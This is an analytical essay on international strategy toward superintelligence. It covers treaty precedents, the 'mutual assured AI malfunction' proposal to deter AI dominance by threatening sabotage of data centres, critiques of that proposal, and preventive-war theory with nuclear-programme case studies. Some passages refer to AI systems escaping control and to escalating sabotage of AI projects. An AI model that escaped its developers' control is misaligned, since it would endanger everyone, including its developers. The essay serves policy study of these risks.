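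Giant data centres, like battleships, are expensive, slow to build and hard to hide, but the comparison is less encouraging in other ways. The naval treaties let every country keep a fleet, and one secret battleship would not have changed the balance much. A ban on superintelligence would have to keep the number at zero, since a single system might be enough to dominate. Trained models, unlike battleships, can also be stolen by spies. Japan eventually rejected its smaller share, and China would probably object to a permanent American lead for the same reason. Countries kept spending on other weapons while the naval limits held, and AI companies could similarly respond to a limit on training by working harder on algorithms.

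The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a better match for a complete ban, because most countries joined it and promised never to build the bomb. Some, including West Germany, could probably have built one. But the United States and the Soviet Union kept their bombs while pressing others not to build any, and West Germany had American protection. States have also attacked nuclear programmes that diplomacy failed to stop. No stronger power can protect the United States and China, or safely force them to comply, so they would have to give up superintelligence on much less favourable terms than the countries that gave up the bomb.

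## Deterrence by threat of sabotage

No stronger power can make the United States and China give up superintelligence, but each may be able to stop the other from building it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) based a strategy on that possibility. They called it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stand-off in which neither side can attack without suffering a devastating reply. They expect states to sabotage any rival that bids for AI dominance, whether or not anyone advises it. They want governments to prepare for this, without urging them to attack, so that the threat of sabotage deters such bids and never has to be carried out.

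### Why a bid for dominance would invite sabotage

Suppose Chinese intelligence learns that an American project is about to begin an intelligence recursion. The Americans may be able to dominate China if they keep control of the resulting system, and the system may destroy everyone, including China, if they lose control. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that the project threatens China's survival either way. An American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would do little to reassure China, because even a sincere promise doesn't address the risk of losing control. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, adds that America's allies would also have reason to worry, since an escaped system could harm them too.

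Such a project would also be very vulnerable to sabotage. It needs billions of dollars' worth of chips, in data centres so large and hot that they are easy to find and hard to put underground. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and a rival could disrupt construction in the meantime. The supply chain for the chips is fragile. Hendrycks and Khoja also describe security at most AI companies as "remarkably lax". Protecting all of this would take time and money that the project could otherwise use to get ahead.

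If a rival has a strong reason and the means to stop a project to build superintelligence, the project's owners should expect to lose it before it succeeds. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a government that understands this won't start such a project. Ordinary AI development would continue, but superintelligence would be delayed, giving researchers time to work on control. Hendrycks and Khoja hope this would last for some years, until states can move to an arrangement that is easier to verify.

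Critics at RAND called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these words better describe an attempt to dominate everyone else, and that sabotage in response is self-defence. But a state that races because it fears its rival will race also thinks it is defending itself. Both sides can be in this position in an assurance game, so each may regard its own sabotage as defence and the other's as aggression.

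### The case against a moratorium

Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium, under which countries would stop AI development at once or as soon as tests revealed dangerous abilities. Armed forces want many of those abilities. Without a way to verify compliance, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret and would continue too. Unless someone was ready to enforce the moratorium by force, some state would eventually break it and start a recursion. They claim that MAIM could stabilise the situation "without lengthy treaty negotiations", because states need only recognise the position they are in. This speed is an advantage because AI may reach the dangerous stage before diplomats could finish a treaty.

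Their criticism applies only to a moratorium that relies on goodwill. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), includes inspections and enforcement. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that when Eliezer Yudkowsky called for a moratorium in 2023, he asked that its signatories be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Both camps therefore keep force in reserve, but supporters of a moratorium want an agreement first and would use force against violators, while Hendrycks and colleagues start with the threat and hope that agreements follow.

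### The escalation ladder and the conditions for stability

The threatened responses escalate in steps. A state would begin with espionage to find out what its rival is building. It could then move on to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, armed attacks on data centres and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think armed attacks would probably be unnecessary. Escalating gradually gives the rival several chances to stop, and MIRI notes that it also lets the attacker find out whether a milder measure works before trying a harsher one.

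An escalation ladder helps only if both sides understand each step in the same way. A government that mistakes an attempt to slow one training run for the start of a war may go to war in response. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want the ladder, and each state's readiness to climb it, to be common knowledge. They also want states to declare which kinds of AI project they would not tolerate, tie those thresholds to specific security interests, and revise them in talks as the technology changes.

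Hendrycks and colleagues want large data centres built in remote places, much as the superpowers put missile silos far from big cities during the Cold War, so that an attack would be less likely to harm city residents. Transparency would help a rival tell a dangerous project from a data centre that only serves customers, and leave the second alone. They also suggest that AI systems might one day inspect a site and report only whether it complies, so that foreign inspectors never see the code. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, this would raise the amount of monitoring a state can safely allow. But both governments would have to trust the AI inspector, when neither may fully trust its own AI systems.

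Deterrence by sabotage also requires that neither side protect its projects too well. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against hardening them in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney's December 2025 review of the debate, concludes that supporters of MAIM should not want American companies to reach the highest level of cybersecurity. This is hard to reconcile with Hendrycks and colleagues' aim of keeping powerful models away from terrorists. Companies would have to keep criminals out while remaining vulnerable to Chinese intelligence agencies, which will be difficult if AI gives criminals the skills of such an agency.

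### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What sets off the response | A nuclear attack | A project that could bring dominance |
| What the response threatens | The attacker's cities and people | The AI project, at least at first |
| When the response comes | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| Whether the victim can recover | Barely, if at all | Usually, by repairing the damage and starting again |
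| What must survive an attack | Enough weapons to retaliate | Nothing, because AI projects have to stay exposed |

The difference in timing matters most, and Tan uses a formula to explain it. A nuclear power that considers a surprise attack has some chance, π, of destroying its enemy's weapons before the enemy can use them. If it succeeds, it gains V. If it fails, it suffers damage D, and the attack costs I either way. Attacking is worthwhile only if

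V > (I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π

If D is 100 and I is 1, an attack with an even chance of success is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than 102. If the chance of success is one in ten, the prize must be worth more than 910. Missiles hidden in submarines keep the chance of success very low, so hardly any prize is big enough to justify an attack.

Tan finds nothing equivalent in a race to AGI. If the winner keeps control of its system, it dominates the loser, which can no longer retaliate, and if it loses control, the loser suffers too. A threat to respond after a rival succeeds is therefore empty, so a state that wants to deter its rival has to threaten to act beforehand.

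Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026) that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided direct war because neither could disarm the other by striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first a standing policy. Hendrycks and Khoja had already accepted that MAIM means acting first, and compared it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They write that they use MAD to explain the idea, but that their argument depends on features of AI. Iran is a discouraging comparison, though, because it had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

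A sabotaged project can start again, which makes the threat of sabotage less frightening but easier to believe. A country that has already suffered a nuclear attack gains little by retaliating, so strategists have long found it hard to explain why it would. Sabotage has an obvious purpose when a state carries it out, and it need not be suicidal.

In their April 2025 essay *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence stable. They find that MAIM lacks four of them: a clear threshold, visible violations, attacks that the victim can trace and a shared understanding of the situation. They are unsure whether it has the other three, the ability to survive a first strike, a response that reliably works and weapons that don't escape control. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that some of these features don't apply. MAIM doesn't depend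 on retaliation, so it doesn't need forces that survive an attack, and fear of sabotage can deter even if nobody can prove who did it. They are right about that, but a state still has to notice a dangerous project, decide that it has gone too far and be able to stop it.

### Can a state see a rival's progress in time?

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that MAIM relies on countries observing each other's progress, and that this is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. Secrecy is only part of the difficulty. MIRI points out that even a model's developers can't be sure what it will be able to do. Abilities advance together, so a model built for programming may also turn out to be good at AI research. Developers have failed to predict how well their next model would do at narrow tasks such as finding software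 flaws. They can also make a finished model more capable with further training or better tools, so any test results a rival has heard about may be out of date. A foreign government would have to judge a model's abilities from spies' reports.

The measurements from 2026 support this objection. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR could estimate only very roughly how much the company had sped up. A spy with partial access would struggle to tell a company that had barely sped up from one working almost three times as fast.

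Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies need little encouragement to spy on foreign AI companies, and that weak security makes this easy. They expect Chinese analysts to understand the importance of AI as well as American ones do. They also argue that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM, and that their proposals for transparency would reduce that danger. This is a good answer to people who blame MAIM for creating the danger, but a weaker one to those who doubt that MAIM would work, because a government that can't tell when its rival is close to superintelligence can't carry out its threat at the right moment.

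Delaney observes that even if spying gave China an accurate picture of American research, China might still fail to predict the consequences, especially since many influential people there doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. A recursion that took weeks could also surprise China, while a very slow one might never give the United States a decisive lead. Delaney thinks a recursion lasting months to years would probably leave China enough time to notice and respond.

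### Where is the threshold if automation is gradual?

Hendrycks and colleagues name one threshold, the intelligence recursion itself, and Hendrycks and Khoja think a rival would be justified in disrupting a recursion. MIRI objects that this is about as late as a threshold could be. If the recursion took only days or weeks, nobody would have time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months to years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. If those projections were wrong, states could use inspections to enforce an earlier threshold.

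Gradual automation is a more serious problem. Wildeford and Delaney call it "salami slicing", in which a state advances by steps that are each too small to justify an attack. AI research is already becoming automated gradually, although people still set the priorities at OpenAI. A company could keep a few people in charge of priorities indefinitely, and its research would never become "fully autonomous".

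Those few people might not slow the company much. By Amdahl's law, if AI did nine-tenths of the work almost instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go ten times as fast, which is the overall speed-up that Hendrycks and colleagues assume for a recursion. Chips might limit the speed-up to less than that, but they would limit a full recursion too.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a deterrent doesn't need a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that they might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They have never specified how destructive it would have to be, and no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. Laws also work with vague words such as "reasonable". Delaney adds that NATO countries have not said exactly when they would shoot down a Russian aircraft, yet Russia would probably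 be bolder if it knew they never would.

These examples show that a vague threat can have some effect, but they differ from AI research. A blackout or an aircraft crossing a border happens on a particular day, and everyone can see it. Courts decide what is reasonable, but no court can decide that for the United States and China. A vague threat might therefore discourage a sudden dash for superintelligence without stopping a leader that automates a little more of its research each month.

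Hendrycks and Khoja also suggest that if talks fail, early acts of sabotage can show a rival that it has crossed a line. But the rival will understand this only if it knows who carried out the sabotage and why. Covert sabotage may slow a company's project, but a company that mistakes it for an ordinary software fault will repair the fault and carry on, unaware that it has crossed a line.

MIRI would move the threshold much earlier, to the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Rivals can monitor these activities more easily than automated research, but states would have to give up or delay some beneficial AI as well. The earlier threshold would bring MAIM very close to the limit on training that Scher and colleagues propose.

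Mazarr doubts that a usable threshold exists. He expects superintelligence to arrive through "a thousand incremental steps", earlier in some fields than in others, with years between a discovery and a practical advantage. If he is right, no single step would let one country dominate, and MAIM would be unnecessary as well as unworkable. Hendrycks and Khoja believe that a recursion could break this pattern by turning a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. The evidence from 2026 doesn't settle the matter. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled, which is faster than Mazarr's view might suggest but far slower than the recursion Hendrycks and Khoja fear.

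### Would sabotage cause more than a delay?

In an essay that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr object that a state loses its project whether it stops to avoid sabotage or is sabotaged. It may as well continue and hope that the sabotage doesn't happen or fails.

MIRI doubts that sabotage would even end a state's project. Developers save copies of a model during training and can go back to the last good one. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. Chips of different types, spread across sites with different operators, would be even harder to damage all at once.

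A rough calculation shows how effective sabotage would have to be. Suppose a government thinks victory would be worth 100 times what the project costs. Even if sabotage succeeds nine times out of ten, the remaining chance of victory is worth ten times the cost, so the government should still try. To deter it through sabotage alone, a rival would need to succeed more than 99% of the time. With a 90% success rate, the rival would also have to threaten further harm worth more than ten times the project's cost. This is why MIRI expects states to move from denial (making the project fail) to punishment (attacking other things the other side values), which it considers much more likely to escalate.

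Real governments may be easier to deter than that. MIRI acknowledges that many leaders dislike risk and might give up a project that would probably fail, even one with a high expected value. A government that fears losing control of its own AI will also value victory less. MAIM would therefore work best against a government that already has serious doubts about racing.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. A racing state that expects sabotage has to spend money on protection, which leaves less for research. If the threat applies mainly to a recursion, the state has a reason to choose a less risky method. If it hardens its data centres and ignores repeated warnings, its rivals learn that it intends to dominate them. It is unclear what the rivals should do then. Hendrycks and Khoja mention only "sober next steps", although the threat matters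 most in this case.

The reply about delay is better than it first appears, because how much a delay matters depends on the size of the lead. If the American lead is about three months, sabotage that set American developers back six months would put China three months ahead, provided Chinese developers kept going. China could take the lead without destroying anything permanently, as long as the delay was longer than the American lead.

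The United States could do the same to China. MIRI thinks the two countries might well sabotage each other and both continue more slowly. Neither would gain much on the other, but safety researchers would have more time, which is one of Hendrycks and colleagues' goals. But the sabotage would have to come early. Mazarr and the other RAND critics point out that a state that reaches superintelligence before its rival acts may be able to block the attack.

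### Does the threat hold if projects become smaller or more dispersed?

MAIM depends on AI projects being large and easy to find. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* that better algorithms and chips will keep shrinking the data centre a dangerous project needs, so deterrence can slow AI but can't stop it permanently. Even at the slowest rate of improvement Barnett cites, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 1,200 after four years. A cluster of that size would be much harder for rivals to find.

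Developers could also divide their work among many sites. According to Mazarr and the other RAND critics, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if large projects used AI to find and repair their own security flaws, covert sabotage and cyberattacks might stop working, leaving a rival with nothing to threaten except missiles. The rival would then have lost the lower steps of the escalation ladder, which are supposed to keep a confrontation limited.

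Hendrycks and Khoja reply that leading projects are still large and vulnerable, and that hiding or hardening them would take so long that a country would lose its place in the race. This argument holds for the next few years at most, but they expect MAIM to be needed for only about that long. A defender of MAIM who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's essay suggested that, as technology makes AI projects less vulnerable, states could agree to keep their chips in a few places anyway and to disclose what those chips are doing.

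The same commenter suggests that stealing a model's weights might count as sabotage, because it narrows a lead without damaging anything. Theft could also work against a project spread over many sites. But it would leave two states with a dangerous system instead of one, so it would do nothing to prevent a loss of control.

MAIM relies on mutual vulnerability, but some of its critics now want the United States to make itself less vulnerable. Mazarr recommends dispersing, concealing and defending American AI infrastructure, and *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making it more resilient. If the United States did so, China would find it harder to threaten American projects, and MAIM would be a much weaker deterrent.

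### Would states carry out the threat or give in to it?

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that China would dare to attack American AI projects. They point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja cite much the same position as evidence that vague threats work. But if that position deters attacks on the power grid, it may also deter attacks on American data centres, so their example makes MAIM less convincing when the United States is the country racing.

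Delaney later roughly estimated a 25% chance that the whole argument holds, assuming that the United States is ahead. This is the product of three estimates: a 70% chance that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence, a 60% chance that, if so, Chinese attacks delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States then backs down rather than risk a world war.

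The numbers are one researcher's guesses. The second step counts only attacks that cause a real delay. If China's threat convinced the United States not to race at all, China would have no reason to attack and the step would fail, even though this is the outcome Hendrycks and colleagues most want. The 25% is therefore better understood as the chance that sabotage takes place and works, not the chance that deterrence succeeds.

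### Does MAIM replace negotiation?

Two states can spy on each other and threaten sabotage without signing anything. Hendrycks and Khoja say that minimal versions of MAIM require no new treaties, but that more stable versions include verification and enforcement. Delaney also thinks that whether MAIM could last for years depends crucially on verification, because a state that suspects its rival of a secret project has a reason to start one first.

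Payoffs from a paper on AI racing can illustrate how much verification matters. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* describes the racers' view as a prisoner's dilemma in which each state gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. A state that races alone gets 4, and its rival gets 0. If effective sabotage cut the lone racer's payoff to 2, racing alone would be worse than mutual restraint only when the chance of such sabotage was above 50%.

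Sabotage works only if the rival notices the project, decides to act and succeeds. If the rival notices 60% of projects, acts against 80% of those and stops 80% of the ones it attacks, a project has a 38% chance of being stopped, and cheating is still the better choice. If inspections raise the chance of noticing to 95%, the chance of being stopped rises to 61%, and restraint becomes the better choice. These percentages are invented, but they show how a threat that is too weak on its own could still enforce an agreement that includes inspections.

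Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat to produce the inspections, since a state that fears sabotage has a reason to prove that its projects are harmless. MIRI considers this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat that is supposed to produce them. The state could instead make a threat unrelated to AI, but its rival would have good reason to resist such blackmail.

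Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the process can start with ordinary espionage. Rough knowledge of a rival's projects is enough to make a rough threat of sabotage. That threat gives both sides a reason to accept some transparency, which makes the next threat more precise. They call deterrence "an organic pathway toward cooperation". The sequence is plausible, because governments seldom accept foreign inspectors until they fear something worse. But it requires a series of negotiations, and a state could refuse at any stage.

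The other conditions need agreement too. A government can on its own move its data centres away from cities, but it is unlikely to leave them exposed to sabotage unless its rival does the same. The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar problem with missile defence, and needed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to assure each other that both would stay vulnerable.

Both sides also have to know that the threat exists. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that leaders must already believe in MAIM for it to work. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks and Schmidt argue that the United States must make clear its position on destabilising foreign projects. But none of the Chinese authors discussed earlier has responded to the idea. Hendrycks and Khoja assume that Chinese analysts follow the same reasoning, and official talks would be the most direct way to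 find out whether they do.

*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint is already the rational choice for both countries. If that is right, threats of sabotage could make it harder for the two governments to reassure each other. If it is wrong and the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, MAIM could supply the penalty needed to make restraint rational, but they would still have to agree on which actions to punish and how to detect them.

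Hendrycks and colleagues themselves expect the stand-off to end in an agreement. They hope that once AI has made countries richer and relations have improved, several states will jointly supervise a slow intelligence recursion, accept very little risk and negotiate how to share the benefits. That would require closer cooperation than a moratorium, because the states would have to agree on how to build superintelligence safely as well as when to stop. MAIM can't replace such an agreement, but it might give states more time to reach one and a way to punish anyone who broke it.

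## The risk of preventive war and strategies meant to avoid it

Under MAIM, the great powers would face a standing threat of attack on their AI projects. How much this adds to the danger of war depends on how strong the temptation to attack would be without MAIM. MAIM's critics fear that an AI race could provoke a preventive attack, which is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. A pre-emptive attack, by contrast, is meant to beat an imminent strike.

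### Why a coming shift in power can start a war

War destroys things that both sides value, so two governments that agree on who would probably win should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gives two main reasons why they sometimes fail. First, governments hide their strength and exaggerate their resolve, so they may not agree on who would win. The second reason is the commitment problem. Nobody can enforce a bargain between great powers, so a state that expects to grow stronger can't bind itself to keep the bargain once it has.

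This can make war rational. For example, suppose two states dispute something worth 1 a year to whoever holds it. Both discount the future by 10% a year, so holding all of it for ever is worth 10 today. A war would cost each side 2 and give the winner everything. The declining state has a 50% chance of winning now, but only a 30% chance from next year.

If the declining state fights now, it can expect 5 − 2 = 3. If it waits, its rival can offer it at most everything at stake this year, which is worth 1. From next year, the rival will offer just enough to avoid a war. By then a war would be worth only 3 − 2 = 1 to the declining state, or 0.9 in today's terms. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, so the declining state attacks.

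Both could have done much better. If the rising state kept 60% for ever, it would get 6 and its rival 4, while war gives each of them an expected 3. The rising state would gladly promise this today, but next year it would have every reason to ask for more, and both sides know it. In Fearon's model, the declining state attacks if

δ × p<sub>2</sub> − p<sub>1</sub> > c × (1 − δ)<sup>2</sup>

where p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> are the rising state's chances of winning now and later, c is what war costs the declining state, and δ is how much next year's gains count today. In the example, the left-hand side is 0.13 and the right-hand side is 0.02.

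Whether the declining state attacks depends on the size of the shift. If its chance of winning fell only to 45%, waiting would be worth 3.25 and it would not attack. Powell (2006) finds the same basic mechanism behind several kinds of war, in which power shifts so far and so fast that concessions made now can't compensate for the later loss. An intelligence explosion could shift power further and faster than anything before it.

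The cost of war matters too. In the original example, the declining state would hold back if fighting cost it more than 4, and a nuclear war would cost far more than that. (The formula assumes that the rising state's later demands stop short of everything, which is no longer true once war costs more than 3.)

The declining state in this model fears the peace it will have to accept later, rather than an invasion. In 1914 German leaders worried that Russia's growing army would let it press its claims in the Balkans, where its gains might break up Austria-Hungary. Russia could have promised restraint, but the promise would have meant little once Russia was stronger. This fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, though Fearon doesn't think it caused the First World War by itself, since they seem to have hoped that Russia would back down.

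Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, applies the argument to superintelligence. A country that breaks a treaty normally loses trade and allies, so it has some reason to keep its word. A country with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore those penalties. Delaney thinks a country that builds superintelligence alone is more likely than not to gain that advantage. A reader who had looked into the question put the chance below 10%, because even superhuman hackers and drone swarms would struggle to defeat a nuclear power. If the chance is that low, rivals have far less reason to attack.

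Hidden information adds to the danger. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders felt almost certain of victory, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan couldn't correct the Russians without revealing its war plans. A government with an unusually capable AI model would have the same difficulty, because a convincing demonstration might show its rival how to copy the model or defend against it.

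Fearon suggests that a rising state could avoid preventive war by giving away some of its new strength. In the nineteenth century, states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains. A state leading in AI could similarly give its rival access to chips or models before the gap became too wide, though it would be hard to win domestic support for this. Delaney's suggestions include better lie detection for leaders who sign treaties, and a superintelligence that refuses to help its own country subjugate others. A rival would have to believe that the refusal was genuine and that nobody could train it away.

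### Whether AGI would shift power enough

Thirty years after setting out the commitment problem, Fearon argued in an essay for the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues that AGI probably won't create one serious enough to justify attacks between nuclear powers. The essay uses the example of North Korea, which has a tiny economy and about 7% of the population of the United States. Its nuclear weapons still make it quite secure against invasion, and the United States, despite its superiority, hasn't even forced it to stop building them.

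Before nuclear weapons, the stronger side in a war between great powers could win even if it cared less about the outcome. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can outbid a richer one. On this view, AGI could make a country enormously rich without letting it conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

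Fearon doubts that AGI could provide the near-perfect defence or disarming first strike needed to escape this situation. The rival could respond with decoys, random launch plans and submarines hidden in large lakes. It could also smuggle small nuclear bombs into the attacker's country. That might restore deterrence, but a government that discovered a foreign bomb in one of its ports could well go to war. Fearon accepts that trying to restore deterrence could itself be dangerous.

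Fearon's argument addresses only one of the two reasons Hendrycks and colleagues give for sabotage. Fearon offers no considered view on AI systems that threaten security by acting on their own. A government could agree that American superintelligence would never disarm China and still want to stop its development in case it escaped control.

Karl Mueller of RAND points out in the same collection that even a groundless fear of being disarmed could prompt an attack. Fearon considers a planned surprise attack unlikely and sees more risk in a crisis where each side fears the other will strike first.

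### When leaders would attack

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, examine the decision to attack more closely. Four things shape it:

- how large, rapid and lasting a shift in power leaders expect
- how well different kinds of preventive action would work
- what those actions would cost
- whether leaders think that conflict with the stronger rival, or submission to its demands, is inevitable

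Clark (2025), one of Anthropic's founders, quotes an account of the worst case in the newsletter *Import AI 430*. Leaders might "roll the iron dice" and start a preventive war only if they believed that AGI would bring a decisive and irreversible shift, that it would leave them at the mercy of enemies committed to destroying them, and that force could prevent this without leading to a general war.

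Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but they don't estimate it. Their conclusion is plausible because so many beliefs have to coincide. If four conditions were independent and each had an even chance of being met, all four would hold only about 6% of the time. They wouldn't be independent, since a leader who expects AGI to be decisive will probably also expect harsh demands from whoever gets it. But a leader who fears a rival that much may also expect it to retaliate, which is a reason not to attack.

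*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* keeps the earlier version's other main finding, that states are more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. MAIM's supporters usually imagine the opposite case, in which a follower sabotages the leader. There are good reasons to expect the leader to attack, since a country that already has AGI knows what it can do, may be able to use it in the attack, and faces a rival that can't yet respond with its own. But if followers expect to be attacked, losing the race becomes even worse for them, which gives them more reason to act before the leader succeeds.

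RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* ("Geopolitical Risks in a Race to Artificial General Intelligence") notes that uncertainty about AGI might make the pressure to attack especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks over an unclear danger. Sarah Kreps argues in the 2025 collection that a long, ambiguous period before AGI is the main threat to stability, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies in effect that speed makes developers cut corners on safety. Kreps's proposal also assumes that racing countries would show each other their progress, which is hard to reconcile with their reasons for racing.

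Clark concludes that the officials who take AI seriously are also the ones most likely to consider attacking a rival's programme. Keeping officials ignorant would be a poor solution, because they might suddenly realise during a crisis how important AI is.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Governments have faced a similar choice about rivals' nuclear programmes. The closest precedent for the United States and China is an attack on China's nuclear programme that the United States considered in the early 1960s but never carried out. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson describe the episode in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000), a history based on declassified American documents.

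President Kennedy greatly feared a Chinese bomb. In July 1963 he asked his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. American officials then studied air strikes, sabotage and raids by Chinese Nationalist agents from Taiwan.

Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, argued against attacking China's nuclear facilities. He thought a small Chinese arsenal would change the military balance too little to justify the risks, and that China could rebuild whatever the United States destroyed. In September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. China carried out its first test a month later. American analysts had expected a plutonium bomb, but China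 used enriched uranium, so even a successful strike on the suspected plutonium works might not have prevented the test.

In Burdette and Demelash's terms, the expected shift in power was fairly small and force looked ineffective. The case suggests that even a much stronger country may hold back from attacking a feared rival. It is only partly reassuring about AI, because officials might have decided differently if they had expected China to dominate the United States.

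On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Israeli leaders believed would produce plutonium for bombs. The strike didn't lead to a wider war. But *Revisiting Osirak* (Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, 2011), which draws on Iraqi sources, found that Iraq's nuclear work had lacked clear direction before the attack. Afterwards Saddam Hussein ordered a secret and much more determined weapons programme based on enriching uranium, and its staff grew from hundreds to thousands.

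Defenders of the strike can answer that Iraq still had no bomb ten years later, when the Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the programme. Both sides may be right, because the attack closed one route to a bomb but increased Iraq's efforts on another that foreign governments found harder to detect. If sabotaging a large AI data centre had the same effect, the surviving project would be slower but better hidden, and its rivals would know less about when to act again.

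A later Israeli strike, in 2007, seems to have worked better. It destroyed a reactor that Syria was building in secret with North Korean help, and Syria apparently never replaced it. Syria depended on one site and on foreign expertise, whereas the United States and China have many data centres and thousands of experts.

The Stuxnet worm, a covert sabotage attack that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, changed the speed of Iran's centrifuges while showing operators normal readings. It damaged about a thousand centrifuges around the end of 2009, but Iran replaced them and continued to accumulate enriched uranium. The attack didn't start a war, though American officials later blamed Iran for cyberattacks on American banks. This supports Hendrycks and colleagues' hope that sabotage can stay limited, but also suggests that limited sabotage may achieve only a short delay.

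Individual cases can mislead, so in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps looked for patterns across cases from 1941 to 2000 in which states attacked, or seriously considered attacking, another country's nuclear facilities. States were more likely to do so if the two countries had previously fought each other, if the country building the bomb was highly autocratic, and if their foreign policies diverged. All three conditions apply to a possible American attack on China, which the United States fought in Korea, but the autocracy condition does not apply to a possible Chinese attack on the United States.

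Their study counts plans as well as attacks, so it is better evidence of what governments are tempted to do than of what they do. It also concerns countries that didn't yet have nuclear weapons, whereas the United States or China could answer an attack on its AI projects with hundreds of warheads or more. That difference probably matters more than the study's three conditions combined.

### AGI Rideout

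Mueller divides ways to prevent an attack into protecting the target, threatening retaliation and rewarding restraint. Threats of retaliation are weak against cyberattacks, sabotage or assassinations that nobody can trace, so RAND's recent strategies rely more on protection and reassurance.

Frelinger and Mueller rely mainly on protection. They want American AI to become hard to knock out, as the superpowers' nuclear forces did. Once the superpowers had hidden missiles in submarines and hardened silos, they could "ride out" a nuclear attack, meaning absorb it and still respond. The United States would also develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons, so that getting AGI first wouldn't let the rival win a war. Frelinger and Mueller want the country to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AI takes and to keep its long-term options open, rather than to win the race or slow it.

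Resilience works by making an attack less likely to succeed. Suppose a government rates the harm it would suffer from a rival's victory at 100, and from attacking the rival's project at 20. It should attack if it sees more than a 20% chance of preventing the victory. If the rival spreads out its data centres and cuts that chance from 50% to 10%, attacking no longer makes sense. But if the government rates the harm from defeat at 1,000, even a 10% chance of preventing it reduces the expected harm by 100, five times the harm from attacking. Resilience is therefore least effective against a government that fears for its existence.

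Rideout would be expensive. The United States would need spare data centres, power supplies and chips, and training across many sites can be less efficient than training at one. The preparations would also take years, and a rival that saw them under way might attack before they were finished. This is the commitment problem again, because the United States could not credibly promise to use its protected projects only for peaceful purposes.

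Frelinger and Mueller's approach also does little about loss of control in the leading project. Defences against a rival's AI-enabled weapons might help against an escaped system, but making an American project impossible to sabotage would protect it even from a justified attack.

### Mutual restraint and resilience

Mazarr's "Resilient Equilibrium" strategy adds reassurance to protection. The United States and China would formally pledge not to attack each other's AI projects. They would also be open about their military doctrines and cooperate on dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Each would refrain from using new AI capabilities in ways that seemed intended to subjugate the other.

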